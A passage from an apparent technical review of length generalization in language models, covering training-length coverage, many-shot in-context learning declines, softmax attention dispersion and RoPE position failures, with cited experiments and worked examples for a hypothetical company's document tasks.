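aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

If a is 100, a model that starts at 10% reaches 92%, and one that starts at 0.1% reaches only 9%. A model that starts at 0 stays there, whatever the value of a. The formula describes an ideal result, and real training is less efficient. With eight attempts per problem, as in this study, a model that starts at 0.1% gets all eight wrong about 99% of the time, and then it has nothing to learn from.

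The company's engineers should therefore run their retraining test with supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on the model finding a correct answer by itself. If they used reinforcement learning and saw no improvement, missing training data could still be the cause.

Two other results from Ni and colleagues don't fit a simple link between coverage and performance. In one, models that had practiced only two-step and three-step problems at first solved no one-step problems, but reinforcement learning on one-step problems raised their accuracy by 6%, probably because every longer problem includes single steps and the models already had most of the skill. In the other, five-character strings made up a third of the pretraining data, but the models still failed to give exact answers to them. Each answer had to end with three plus signs, and in the examples the paper shows, the models wrote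 two. The later fine-tuning may have caused this mistake, because it used only six-character and seven-character strings, which never need three plus signs.

### Choosing which lengths to train on

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared three ways of choosing training lengths. The models had to add a series of numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 2 or 5. The researchers trained some models only on series of the maximum length, and others on an even mix of all lengths from two numbers up to the maximum. A third group got every available series of the shortest length, then every available series of the next length, and so on.

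At twice the maximum training length, the transformers were close to chance with all three methods, and none scored above 0.04 on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. Many of these models had never learned the task within the training range, so their failure on longer series doesn't show whether length was the cause. But some clearly had learned it. With division by 2 and up to ten numbers, transformers needed fewer than 1,000 examples to learn to give the answer directly, yet they were at chance with 20 numbers. The answer was a single number in both cases, so the longer input must have been enough to cause the failure. This makes the result more relevant to the company's lookup questions than the experiments with copied strings are.

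Missing training data did not cause every type of model to fail. The researchers also tested recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a fixed-size memory. When training gave them the correct running total after each number, most scored about 1.00 at twice the maximum training length. Transformers trained with the same running totals stayed near chance.

The number of examples each model needed shows how differently they learned. These figures are for series of up to ten numbers and division by 5. Each model has the form of training that suited it best, which was writing out the running totals after the whole series for the transformer, and giving a total after each number for the LSTM, a common recurrent network:

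| Training lengths | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Only the maximum (10) | 30 examples | 70 examples |
| Even mix of 2 to 10 | 1,100 | 107 |
| Shortest first | 2.4 million | 148 |

There are about 2.44 million different series with two to nine numbers. The transformer therefore seems to have learned to handle ten numbers only when series of that length appeared in its training. The LSTM needed 148 examples, none with more than four numbers.

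Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared one transformer trained on all lengths with separate transformers for each length. The separate models together needed 28% as many examples as the single model. Training on one length apparently didn't help with the others and even made them harder to learn. If the company's model behaves like this, thousands of five-document bundles will do little to make up for a shortage of large ones.

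### No examples compared with a few

Most of these experiments compare many examples with none, but the company also needs to know how much a few can help. The percentages in the papers can mislead here, because a small share of a large dataset can still be many examples. The smallest share of harder problems that Ni and colleagues included in pretraining was 2.5%, or nearly 1.7 million of 67 million examples. For three-step problems, this was enough for reinforcement learning to raise accuracy by about 8%.

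The experiments on long answers used numbers of examples closer to the company's. The general chat data used by Bai and colleagues contained about 180 answers above 2,000 words. The model trained on it scored 25.7 for requests of 2,000 to 4,000 words and 0 for longer ones, so 180 examples spread over a wide range of lengths were not enough. The later study got good results with 666. Going by these figures, 5 large bundles may do little for the company, but 500 should be enough to produce a visible effect if missing coverage is the cause. The comparison is rough because the two studies started from different versions of the model and selected their examples differently.

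A few examples can be enough when the model already has the necessary skill. Zhao and colleagues found that models quickly learned a new combination of steps when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. The new problems differed from the old ones in type, not length, and the models learned faster when the two were more alike. The company's result will probably depend on how much a 40-document bundle resembles the bundles its model already handles.

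### From small models to large ones

Researchers train small models from scratch so that they know everything the models were trained on. If no training string has seven characters, they can be certain that the model had no training on that length. The company can't be as certain about its supplier's pretraining data. Researchers can use small models to prove that missing coverage can cause a sudden and complete failure, but not to measure how much of that effect remains after pretraining on trillions of tokens.

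The results from larger models are mixed. In the experiments on answer length and on two-step problems, fine-tuning imposed narrow limits on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But those limits were on how much the models wrote and how many steps they took, which are habits that fine-tuning teaches directly. Finding a date in a longer prompt may depend more on skills from pretraining. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* did vary the number of documents in its fine-tuning experiment, and found that training on large prompts also helped with small ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the opposite in small transformers.

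The laboratory tasks also differ from the company's lookup questions. Every symbol in a 16-symbol string affects the answer, but a model could answer a lookup question by finding the right document and ignoring how many others there are. Tally questions are closer to the laboratory tasks, so the small-model results are a better reason to expect trouble with tallies than with lookups. Tests that vary the number of in-context examples are closer to the company's situation, since they add whole items to the prompt of a pretrained model.

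## When the extra inputs are examples to learn from

In several experiments, accuracy fell as models were given more in-context examples. This is more surprising than the harm that extra documents sometimes do, since most of the extra documents in a large bundle have nothing to do with the user's question. Each in-context example shows the model another case with its correct answer, so 50 examples carry more information about a task than five. Accuracy should therefore rise with more examples, or at worst level off once the model has learned what it can from them.

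Suppose the company also has to sort incoming letters into its own categories, such as "renewal" or "disputed invoice". Its engineers put labeled letters in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. Accuracy improves as they add up to 50 letters, but is worse at 200. The reason may be that the model was never trained on prompts with 200 examples. However, in the one case that mathematicians have fully worked out, going past the trained number of examples does no harm.

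### A model simple enough to solve

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) studies a transformer with a single attention layer trained on linear regression. In the simplest case, this means finding the number that each input is multiplied by to get its output. A prompt might contain the pairs (2, 6) and (−1, −3), followed by the input 5. The rule here is "multiply by 3", so the answer is 15. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Every training prompt has N examples, and a test prompt can have a different number, M.

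Zhang and colleagues proved which solution training arrives at. If each input is a single number that is 0 on average and has a variance of 1, their result reduces to this:

prediction = new input × average of (input × output) over the M examples × N / (N + 2)

The middle part estimates the rule. If the rule is "multiply by w", then input × output equals w × input². The squared inputs average about 1, so the average of input × output is near w. With only a few examples, the estimate can be well off, because their squared inputs may average 0.6 or 1.5.

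The last factor, N / (N + 2), corrects for that noise by pulling the estimate toward zero. This correction minimizes the average squared error when a prompt has N examples. For a model trained with eight examples per prompt, the factor is 0.8, and it is fixed in the model's parameters. If a user supplies thousands of examples, the noise almost disappears but the correction stays, so the model multiplies by 2.4 when it should multiply by 3.

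The same result gives the exact size of the error. The table shows it as a share of the error from always answering zero:

| Examples in the test prompt | Trained with 8 examples | Trained with 38 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 23% |
| 32 | 8% | 5.9% |
| 128 | 5% | 1.7% |
| No limit | 4% | 0.25% |

In both columns, the error keeps falling as the number of examples in the test prompt grows well beyond the most in any training prompt. The model trained with eight examples is slightly better when the test prompt also has eight, because its correction suits that number. With more examples it soon falls behind, and its error never drops below 4%.

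For inputs with any number of features, Zhang and colleagues show that the error beyond that of the best possible linear rule is at most of the order of 1/M + 1/N², ignoring factors that depend on the inputs. The 1/M part comes from noise in the test examples, and the 1/N² part is the leftover correction. Doubling the number of examples in the test prompt halves only the first part, while doubling the number in the training prompts cuts the second to about a quarter.

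The number of examples each training prompt needs depends on how much there is to learn from them. With 40 examples per training prompt, the floor is about 0.2% for one feature and about 12% for 20 independent features of equal variance. It is higher with 20 features because the model has to estimate 20 numbers instead of one and the correction is much stronger.

If real models behaved like this one, training on short prompts would make accuracy level off too early but never fall. The company's engineers saw accuracy fall between 50 and 200 letters, so the theory can't explain their result on its own.

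### When the examples themselves change

One such cause is a change in the distribution of the examples' inputs. In the simple model, suppose the inputs at test time are typically twice as large as in training. Their squares then average 4 instead of 1, and the estimate of the rule comes out about four times too large. Adding examples doesn't help, because it only brings the average closer to the wrong value. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model still worked with new rules and with noisy outputs, but not with a changed distribution of inputs. Training the one-layer model on prompts with varied input distributions did not solve the problem. Larger transformers with ordinary attention were more robust in their experiments, especially when trained on varied input distributions.

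The mix of rules in training matters too. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar one-layer model, trained on a limited collection of rules and tested on rules from a different distribution. It derives a formula for the error, part of which depends on how well the two distributions match. Training on more distinct rules lowered the error when the distributions matched well, but could raise it when they matched badly. The same measure of match also predicted how well ordinary transformers did on this regression task. The analysis uses prompts of one length, so it covers the effect of the training rules, not of the number of examples in the prompt.

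Several assumptions behind these results fail in a language model:

- The simple model divides by the actual number of examples, so its estimate has the right scale at any M. Ordinary attention spreads a fixed total weight over everything in the prompt, including examples that don't help.
- Its examples have no order or position. In a language model, 200 letters put some examples at distances from the question that may have been rare in training.
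- Every example is equally relevant and correctly described by one rule. The company's labeled letters vary in length, quality and relevance.
- All training prompts have the same number of examples, whereas pretraining text contains an unknown mixture.

The theory is still useful as a baseline, much like the error-accumulation formula for tallies. It predicts that, if nothing else interferes, error falls steadily toward a floor as examples are added.

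### Examples that are longer than the ones in training

Performance did fall in an experiment with small transformers, after only one example. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, letters have numerical values linked by fixed rules. For example, B might always be A plus 1, and C always B plus 2. The full chains have 5 to 15 letters, but the training prompts contain only fragments of 2 to 6, mixed with unrelated letters, as in A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1. In the test, the model must write out the full chain, which never appears in training.

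With no example in the prompt, the models could calculate each value correctly when given the steps before it, but they almost never produced the letters in the right order. Accuracy jumped when the prompt included one worked example, which shows the order. A second, third or fourth example repeats the same order with different numbers, so it adds nothing the models need, and accuracy leveled off or declined.

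According to the paper, this decline occurs because each worked example in the test is longer than any in training. If the model trained on three-letter fragments of an eight-letter chain, each test example contains five letters that a training fragment would have left out, and four examples contain 20. The number of examples was not new, since the training prompts also contained several each.

To check this, the researchers took four settings in which accuracy had declined and tested the same models on shorter chains. They tested the model trained on three-letter fragments on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 letters. Extra examples did no harm when the chains were close to the trained length, but the decline appeared as the chains got longer. The number of examples was the same throughout, so this is fairly good evidence that it isn't the sole cause. The test doesn't completely isolate the mismatch,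 because longer chains also make the whole prompt longer.

Versions with 117 million and 774 million parameters also improved when the prompt included examples, but their results were less stable. The paper suggests overfitting (learning the training data too exactly) as a possible reason.

The company could run into this if its engineers used solved document bundles as examples. With three bundles of 40 documents each, any trouble may come from the number of documents per bundle rather than the number of bundles.

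### The same number of examples, but of a different kind

Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, kept the number of examples constant and varied their content. Each training prompt had 40 examples, and each test prompt had 39 examples and a question. Some examples showed the intermediate steps, and others gave only the answer.

They first trained transformers from scratch on puzzles made of abstract symbols. The largest model, trained only on examples with steps, got about 93% of answers right when every example in the test prompt showed its steps, but only about 18% when none did. Removing the steps also removes information, so part of this drop might have been unavoidable. But a second model, whose training prompts mixed the two kinds of example, got about 78% on the same prompts without steps, so most of the drop came from the first model's lack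 of training on such examples.

An engineer measuring accuracy against the number of examples might start with ten carefully worked cases and then fill the prompt with 190 more that have only a label. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the larger number of examples or the lack of working in most of them.

Kothapalli and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, on 1,000 prompts of a similar kind. Each example had four random words. A hidden rule picked two of them, joined their second halves and moved every letter one place forward in the alphabet, so "abcdefgh" and "mnopqrst" would give "fghirstu". Two more such steps led to the answer. The model had to work out from the examples which words to use. Before fine-tuning, this model and seven others got every answer wrong. After fine-tuning, Qwen got 67.5% right when all the examples showed their steps.

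Accuracy tended to fall when the researchers put more than four words in each example. They kept the number of examples the same, so this result doesn't show how a model handles more examples. Lack of training on larger examples may explain the drop, but the puzzle also gets harder, because four words contain six possible pairs for the first step and six words contain 15.

The evidence that variety in training helps is clearer for the models trained from scratch. When trained on four input symbols per example and tested on five, the largest model reached a best accuracy of about 28%. It reached about 38% when training included both three and four symbols. The varied training also changed the number of steps and the number of symbols used in each step, so the gain may not come from the varied input size alone.

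### Training with five examples and testing with ten

To find out whether the number of examples matters, researchers have to vary it in both training and testing. *RARe* (Tejaswi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did part of this with search models. Each example is another query with a document that answers it, and the software picks examples whose queries resemble the user's.

The researchers fine-tuned a model called E5-Mistral-Instruct with five examples per query and tested it with up to ten. They also trained separate versions with 1, 3 and 10 examples and tested each version with its own number. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reward relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. These are averages over ten datasets that were not part of the fine-tuning:

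| Examples in the test prompt | Trained with 5 examples | Trained with the same number as in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.38 | 49.98 |
| 3 | 50.65 | 49.68 |
| 5 | 50.96 | 50.93 |
| 10 | 51.09 | 51.51 |

The averages in the last column come from the paper's scores for the individual datasets. The averages printed in the paper, including 53.16 for ten examples, don't match those scores. The two results for five examples are for the same setup and differ because the paper gives two slightly different scores for one dataset.

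The version trained with five examples did slightly better when given more, and at ten it scored only about 0.4 points below the version trained with ten. This is close to what the theory predicts. However, ten examples are only twice the trained number, while the company's engineers want to go from 50 to 200, a fourfold increase. The trainer also cut sequences at 1,024 tokens, so with long documents some of the ten examples may not have reached the model.

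The results varied by dataset, which the averages don't show. On SciFact, which matches scientific claims with research papers, the model trained with five examples scored 77.1 with no examples in the prompt and 85.1 with ten. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments and counterarguments, its score fell from 62.9 to 60.4. Tejaswi and colleagues note that the example queries for ArguAna were much shorter than the real ones. Here too, a mismatch between the examples and the task is a more likely cause of the decline than the number of examples.

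Adding examples to the prompts of existing search models without further training generally lowered performance. The models had been trained on queries and instructions, and a prompt with examples was a new format. A version of Llama 3 trained only on queries with examples had the opposite problem. It averaged 46.7 on seven datasets when the test queries had no examples, while a version trained without examples averaged 52.9. Including examples in only 70% of the training queries raised the score on test queries without examples to 53.5.

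Examples in the prompt may therefore stop helping a model once it has been fine-tuned on prompts without any. Going from zero examples to one can be a bigger departure from training than going from five to ten.

### Declines with hundreds of examples

Engineers who use a general language model usually can't change its training. They can only add examples to the prompt and check how accuracy changes. Using dozens or hundreds of examples is called many-shot learning. It often works well, but two papers from 2026 report declines in accuracy.

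In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. They chose the tasks for which 100 examples fit in the model's 8,000-token context window. Accuracy was 48.7% with 25 examples, 46.8% with 50 and 46.5% with 100.

The decline of 2.2 percentage points is small and could be partly chance. In the paper's main test, which used 10 examples and all 23 tasks, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 points depending on which examples the researchers drew. The variation is probably larger with only eight tasks. Still, 75 extra examples brought no improvement, which is striking.

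A second result suggests that the extra examples did contain useful information. As a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which later tokens use through attention. Lu and colleagues adjusted these numbers without changing the model's parameters. They hid one example at a time and adjusted the numbers for the rest until the model predicted the hidden example's answer better. After 40 rounds, accuracy was 54.9% with 25 examples, 59.8% with 50 and 62.6% with 100.

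When the same model had more than a single reading to learn from the same examples, its score therefore rose by almost eight points between 25 and 100 examples. This suggests that the examples were useful and the problem was in how the model read them. The result is consistent with too little training on prompts with 100 examples, attention spread too thinly, or a task that needs more computation than one reading allows.

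Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, went up to 1,024 examples. These are some of their results for the model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | No examples | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 20.3% | 54.1% | 78.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 16.9% | 48.4% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% |
| MathQA (mathematics problems) | 1.2% | 35.0% | 48.3% | 23.2% | Out of memory |
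| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.6% | 30.5% | 45.0% | 58.1% | Out of memory |

Accuracy on QNLI fell from 78.0% to 66.7%, and accuracy on MathQA fell by more than half between 256 and 512 examples. Over the same range, another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 76% to 73% on a set of science questions. Ou and colleagues conclude that too many examples can interfere with a model's reasoning, and that the best number depends on the model, the task and the individual question.

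Between 256 and 512 examples, Qwen2.5-7B got worse on four of the seven tasks in the study and better on the other three. It gained 13 points on GSM8K but lost 25 on MathQA, although both are mathematics tasks. Too little training on such large prompts could explain the losses, but it doesn't explain this difference. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell by 15 points when the researchers increased the number of examples from zero to eight. Eight is not an unusual number of examples for a language model, so missing training coverage is a poor explanation for that fall. Whatever caused it may also have contributed to the falls at higher numbers.

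Answer format may be part of the explanation. The researchers counted an answer only if it matched the expected text exactly. QNLI and CoLA each have two possible answers, so a model that guessed in the right format would get about half right. With no examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.3% on QNLI and 16.9% on CoLA. Many of its answers were probably in the wrong format, and the first examples may have taught it little more than the right one. A later decline could also mean that the model had started using another format. To find out, the engineers would need to count unusable answers separately, as they should in any sweep.

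Length is another possibility. At 40 tokens each, 1,024 examples would take up about 41,000 tokens, and distances that long between tokens may have been rare in training even if long lists of examples were not.

### Why these declines do not show a distribution shift

We can't say that 512 examples are outside a model's training distribution without knowing how many examples its training prompts had. For a general language model, nobody outside the developer knows this, and the developer may not know either. Pretraining text contains many passages that work like a prompt with examples, such as exam papers with answers, glossaries and product tables. A 600-entry glossary is in effect a prompt with hundreds of examples. Developers report how many tokens they trained on, but they don't count these passages.

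Unless we know how many examples the training prompts contained, a decline at 512 examples shows that the model handles such prompts badly, but not why. The direct way to find out is the retraining test, using versions of one model trained on prompts with up to 20, 50 or 200 examples.

An easier test can narrow down the cause first. The engineers take the 50 labeled letters that work well and fill the prompt with four copies of each. The prompt now holds 200 examples but no new letters. If accuracy falls as much as it did with 200 different letters, the cause is probably the number of tokens or examples in the prompt. If accuracy stays about the same, they should look at the other 150 letters, which may be mislabeled, less relevant or written in a different style. The test isn't conclusive, because repeated text is unusual and a model may treat it differently.

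As with documents, they should also try several orders, because a model may lean toward whichever category comes last before the question.

### Tables as prompts

Models that make predictions from tables offer a better natural test, because their developers know the training data exactly. A user might supply 5,000 rows about past customers, each marked to show whether the customer renewed a contract, and ask whether a new customer will renew. The model reads the marked rows as a prompt and predicts the missing entry without further training, so each marked row is an in-context example. Developers train these models largely on tables that a program generates, and they choose how many rows each table has.

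The supported table sizes have grown quickly. The first version of TabPFN, the best-known model of this kind, was presented in 2022 for tables with up to 1,000 training rows, and the second in 2025 for up to 10,000. A rival, TabICL, was trained on artificial tables of up to 60,000 rows, and its developers reported in 2025 that it could handle 500,000, more than eight times its training range.

A model's advertised limit may differ from the largest table size it was trained on. Developers may set the limit lower because of memory, or higher because the model did well in tests on larger tables. Using these models as evidence about training coverage therefore requires the row counts of the artificial tables they were trained on.

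If a model's accuracy stops improving at 10,000 rows, the additional rows may contain no new information, or the model may be unable to use them. Fitting a conventional method, such as a set of decision trees, to the same rows helps to decide between the two. If the trees keep improving up to 100,000 rows, the additional rows do contain useful information and the model is failing to use it. The model's plateau would then resemble the floor that Zhang and colleagues derived, and training on larger tables would be the obvious thing to try.

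Training on very large tables takes a lot of compute, however, and may not be the only way. TabICLv2, released in 2026, adapts its attention calculation to the number of rows, which was meant to improve results on large tables without that training. If an adjustment like this is enough, the model had already learned how to use the rows, and the problem was how attention behaves when there are many more of them.

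## What goes wrong inside the model

When a prompt holds more documents or table rows, each one usually gets a smaller share of the model's attention, even if its content is unchanged. Researchers call this attention dispersion. A longer prompt can also contain distances between tokens that the model never learned to handle. In models that process one token at a time, a longer prompt can put the memory into a state that never occurred in training. Any of these problems can produce the same wrong answer, but they leave different traces inside the model. The company's engineers can look for those traces because the company fine-tuned its own model, whereas a customer who can use a model only through an online interface usually can't.

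### How softmax thins attention

A transformer calculates attention in many separate units called heads. In each head, every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, which gives a score for each, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of item k = exp(score of k / θ) ÷ the sum of exp(score / θ) over all n items

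Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and θ is the temperature, normally 1. The weights are always positive and add up to 1. The head outputs the weighted average of the items' values.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that every weight must shrink toward zero as items are added, provided the scores stay within fixed limits. Let M be the highest possible score, m the lowest, and δ the difference between them, which they call the spread. The top of the fraction is at most exp(M/θ). Each of the n terms in the sum is at least exp(m/θ). Therefore

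weight ≤ exp(M/θ) / (n × exp(m/θ)) = exp(δ/θ) / n

Swapping the highest and lowest scores gives a lower limit of exp(−δ/θ) / n. Since δ and θ are fixed, both limits halve when the number of items doubles.

The paper's main theorem shows that ordinary transformers can't escape this result by having scores that grow with the input. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the numbers that represent its tokens start within fixed limits, and each layer only averages them or applies a continuous function to them. The scores therefore stay within limits that don't depend on n. For any threshold, every weight falls below it once the input is large enough.

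To see how fast this happens, we need a realistic spread. Veličković and colleagues measured one in Google's Gemma 2B, using about 4,000 tokens of computer code, and found an average of 5.69 across the heads. Suppose that one target token scores 5.69 higher than every other token, which is the best case that this spread allows. Because exp(5.69) is about 296, the target counts as much as 296 other tokens, and its weight is 296 / (296 + n − 1):

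| Items | Target's weight at θ = 1 | Target's weight at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 99% |
| 4,000 | 7% | 96% |

Halving the temperature doubles every difference between scores, so the target counts as much as about 88,000 other tokens instead of 296 (last column).

### Finding the largest of 16,384 items

Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on a model with a single attention head. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes, and the model had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items and then tested it on sets up to 1,024 times as large as the largest of these. At 16 items the head put nearly all its weight on the right one. As the sets grew, the weights drifted toward an even spread and accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing:

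| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Adaptive temperature is the researchers' partial remedy. The software calculates the weights as usual and measures their entropy, which is 0 when one item has all the weight and at its maximum, log n, when all n items have equal weight. It then uses a curve fitted beforehand to find the temperature for that entropy, and recalculates the weights with it. The temperature never exceeds 1. The method needs no retraining, and it consistently improved performance across ten versions of the model, but never by more than four percentage points.

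The gains were probably small partly because large sets, besides causing dispersion, required the model to make much finer distinctions. With priorities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the highest and second-highest is 1/17 in a set of 16 items and 1/1,025 in a set of 1,024. If the model gives the wrong item the highest score, a lower temperature moves even more weight to that item. Setting the temperature to zero, which would put all the weight on the top-scoring item, can therefore lower accuracy.

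The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 2B to carry out thirty algorithms, such as sorting a list. Adding adaptive temperature only after training did not work well, partly because a number can span several tokens and the fitted curve pushes attention onto a single token. When they used it during fine-tuning as well, the model did better on nearly all the algorithms. It did worse on a few, including two sorting methods, whose inputs took up more of the context window than the curve had been fitted for.

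Engineers can look for dispersion by recording the entropy of each head's attention weights as the prompt grows. They should divide the entropy by log n, its maximum for n items, because this maximum rises with n even if the head works as well as before. The result runs from 0 (all weight on one item) to 1 (an even spread).

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem applies to sufficiently large inputs, which for some heads may be far longer than any real prompt. The widest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and a target with that lead would still have 95% of the weight among 128,000 tokens. In Gemma 7B the widest spread was 32.74, enough for a target with that lead to keep at least half the weight even in a prompt of 100 trillion tokens. Real leads are smaller, since some irrelevant tokens score well above the minimum. Still, the average head is a poor guide to the few heads that find the relevant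 passage, so the engineers should examine those separately.

A model can also answer correctly when attention is thin. Suppose a lease's end date gets 7% of a head's weight and the other 3,999 tokens share the rest. If the other tokens' values largely cancel out in the average, the date can still stand out, and later layers can amplify it. Another head may also have picked out the date. And when the question is how many of 40 contracts expire this year, it is appropriate for a head to spread its weight over all 40.

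Veličković and colleagues prove that dispersion must eventually cause mistakes, but only under narrow conditions. They consider a single item of one kind among many identical items of another. Once the single item's weight is smaller than the computer's rounding error, the model can't distinguish this input from one in which all the items are identical, so it must get at least one of the two wrong. With a spread of 5.69, a mistake is certain beyond about 38,000 items in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, and beyond about 2.5 billion in a 32-bit format. Mistakes can start much earlier, as they did in the experiment, but the proof doesn't show when.

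### Scaling attention with the length of the input

If dispersion causes errors, increasing the differences between scores as the input grows should prevent some of them. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplied each score by s × log n, where s is a number the model learns for each head. If the target's score exceeds every other score by more than 1/s, its weight then approaches 1 rather than 0 as items are added. In the example above, an s that leaves the weights for 16 items unchanged would give the target 99.9% of the weight among 1,000 items. Nakanishi chose a logarithm because, in a preliminary experiment, a model learned a separate multiplier for every length up to 1,024 tokens, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

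Nakanishi trained small models on sequences of 1,024 tokens and asked them to find a seven-digit number in longer texts. The standard model failed beyond short lengths, while the model with scaled attention usually succeeded at about ten times the training length. Nakanishi also added up each head's attention weight on the number's tokens when the model began its answer, and called this total the needle score. At 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best head scored close to zero. Trials with higher needle scores succeeded more often, though the correlation was imperfect. This measurement suits the company's lookup questions because the engineers know which passage holds the answer.

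Before testing, however, Nakanishi changed the position signal of every model to suit longer texts, without further training, and the standard model then got worse even on short texts. Some of scaled attention's advantage may therefore come from being less affected by that change. Switching an already trained model to scaled attention helped only partly.

Tables provide a cleaner test because the order of their rows has no meaning, so distance is unlikely to cause the failure. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) built a task in which the right answer depended on a single row among a growing number of misleading ones. They compared versions of their model trained only on 1,024-row tables. Without scaling, entropy rose and accuracy collapsed by 15,000 misleading rows. Nakanishi's scaling delayed the decline. Their own version, which also adjusts the multiplier to the query,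 kept accuracy at 100% and entropy low. This is the best evidence here that dispersion can cause a large drop by itself, although they designed the task to expose it.

Multiplying attention scores by a factor that grows with length also seems to work better than using a fixed factor. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) tested both in a model that combines attention and recurrent layers, which had to find a fact in a long text. Without scaling, the model performed poorly on texts longer than those in its training. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 helped somewhat, and a multiplier that rose with the logarithm of the position helped most. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025), which adjusts scores by a similar rule, reports that models handled texts at least 16 times as long as those in training.

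Too much scaling also does harm. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified transformer. If the multiplier grows faster than log n, each token attends only to itself and gets no information from the others. If it grows more slowly, all the tokens' representations collapse toward a single direction and the model can't tell them apart. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) combines learned scaling with a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant items a weight of exactly zero. The dispersion proof depends on such weights being impossible.

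### Distances that training never covered

The position signal RoPE can fail even when the number of tokens is small. We can picture each query and key as a set of arrows that turn at different fixed speeds as the position increases. The score for two tokens that are m positions apart is then:

score at distance m = the sum over all arrows of strength × cos(m × speed + offset)

The strength and the offset depend on the content of the two tokens.

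If an arrow makes one full turn every 16,000 tokens and has an offset of zero, its contribution is largest for neighboring tokens and falls to its minimum at a distance of 8,000. A model trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens can learn to use this arrow to reduce attention to distant text. Beyond 8,000 tokens, though, the contribution rises again, and at 16,000 it is the same as for a neighboring token. The formula still produces a score at these distances, but training included no texts long enough to correct it. Arrows that turn at intermediate speeds, like this one, probably caused the collapse that Lu and Zhao's group observed.

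Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, traced how such scores can disrupt a head. In Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo, queries and keys form two tight clusters that point in roughly opposite directions, so most scores are negative. The first token has an unusually small key, so its score is near zero. This is higher than the negative scores, so the token takes most of the weight by default. Researchers call this token an attention sink. It is useful because a head with nothing to look up can leave its weight there without mixing in irrelevant text.

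Rotation gradually spreads the clusters out. Within the training length, the average score between queries and keys fell steadily, so the sink kept working. The average began to rise only past that length, which was about 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two. The clusters then overlapped, some irrelevant tokens scored higher than the sink, and the heads began to attend to the wrong text. This explanation is persuasive because the change came at each model's own training length. Wertheimer and colleagues also trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters in which only some arrows rotate, all fast enough to complete their turns within the training length. These models handled long inputs better than earlier methods that need no extra tuning.

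Engineers can watch for this by plotting the weight on the first token against the length of the prompt. They can also test the effect of distance by adding 15,000 to the position number of every token in the question. Since only differences in position matter, this puts all the documents 15,000 tokens farther from the question without adding any text. If the model then misses a date it found before in a four-document bundle, dispersion can't be the reason, because the number of tokens is the same. A sudden gap in the numbering is unusual, though, so a small loss would be weak evidence that distance is the cause.

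Wu and colleagues provide a finer measurement with software that analyzes queries and keys saved during an ordinary test run. It calculates the share of distances at which the order of a head's scores for two tokens reverses, and how much a score changes when a token moves by one position. In their tests, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from these reversals, and retrieval tasks mainly from scores that hardly differed between neighboring positions. Both problems can occur at distances that training covered, so neither proves that a distance was new to the model.

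### Squeezing positions back into the trained range

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) introduced an influential repair that replaces each position m with m × L / L′, where L is the trained length and L′ is the new one. When the length grows from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, position 32,000 becomes 2,000, and every angle stays within the trained range. Neighboring tokens are then a sixteenth of a position apart, so the model needs some fine-tuning. According to *YaRN* (2023), a few billion tokens were enough, far fewer than pretraining used.

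*The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024), a survey, reports that LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters reached 32,768 tokens in this way after a few hundred training steps, a 16-fold extension (the survey says 32-fold). Models fine-tuned on longer texts without changing their position numbers adapted slowly and did worse. Both groups were trained on long texts, which suggests that the difference came from the angles.

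Interpolation also slows the fast rotations, which the model needs to tell neighboring words apart. YaRN, which many recent models use, avoids this. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that it stretches only the slow rotations to cover the new length and also corrects the attention temperature. Because YaRN changes both the rotations and the temperature, an improvement from it doesn't show whether the problem was unfamiliar angles or dispersion.

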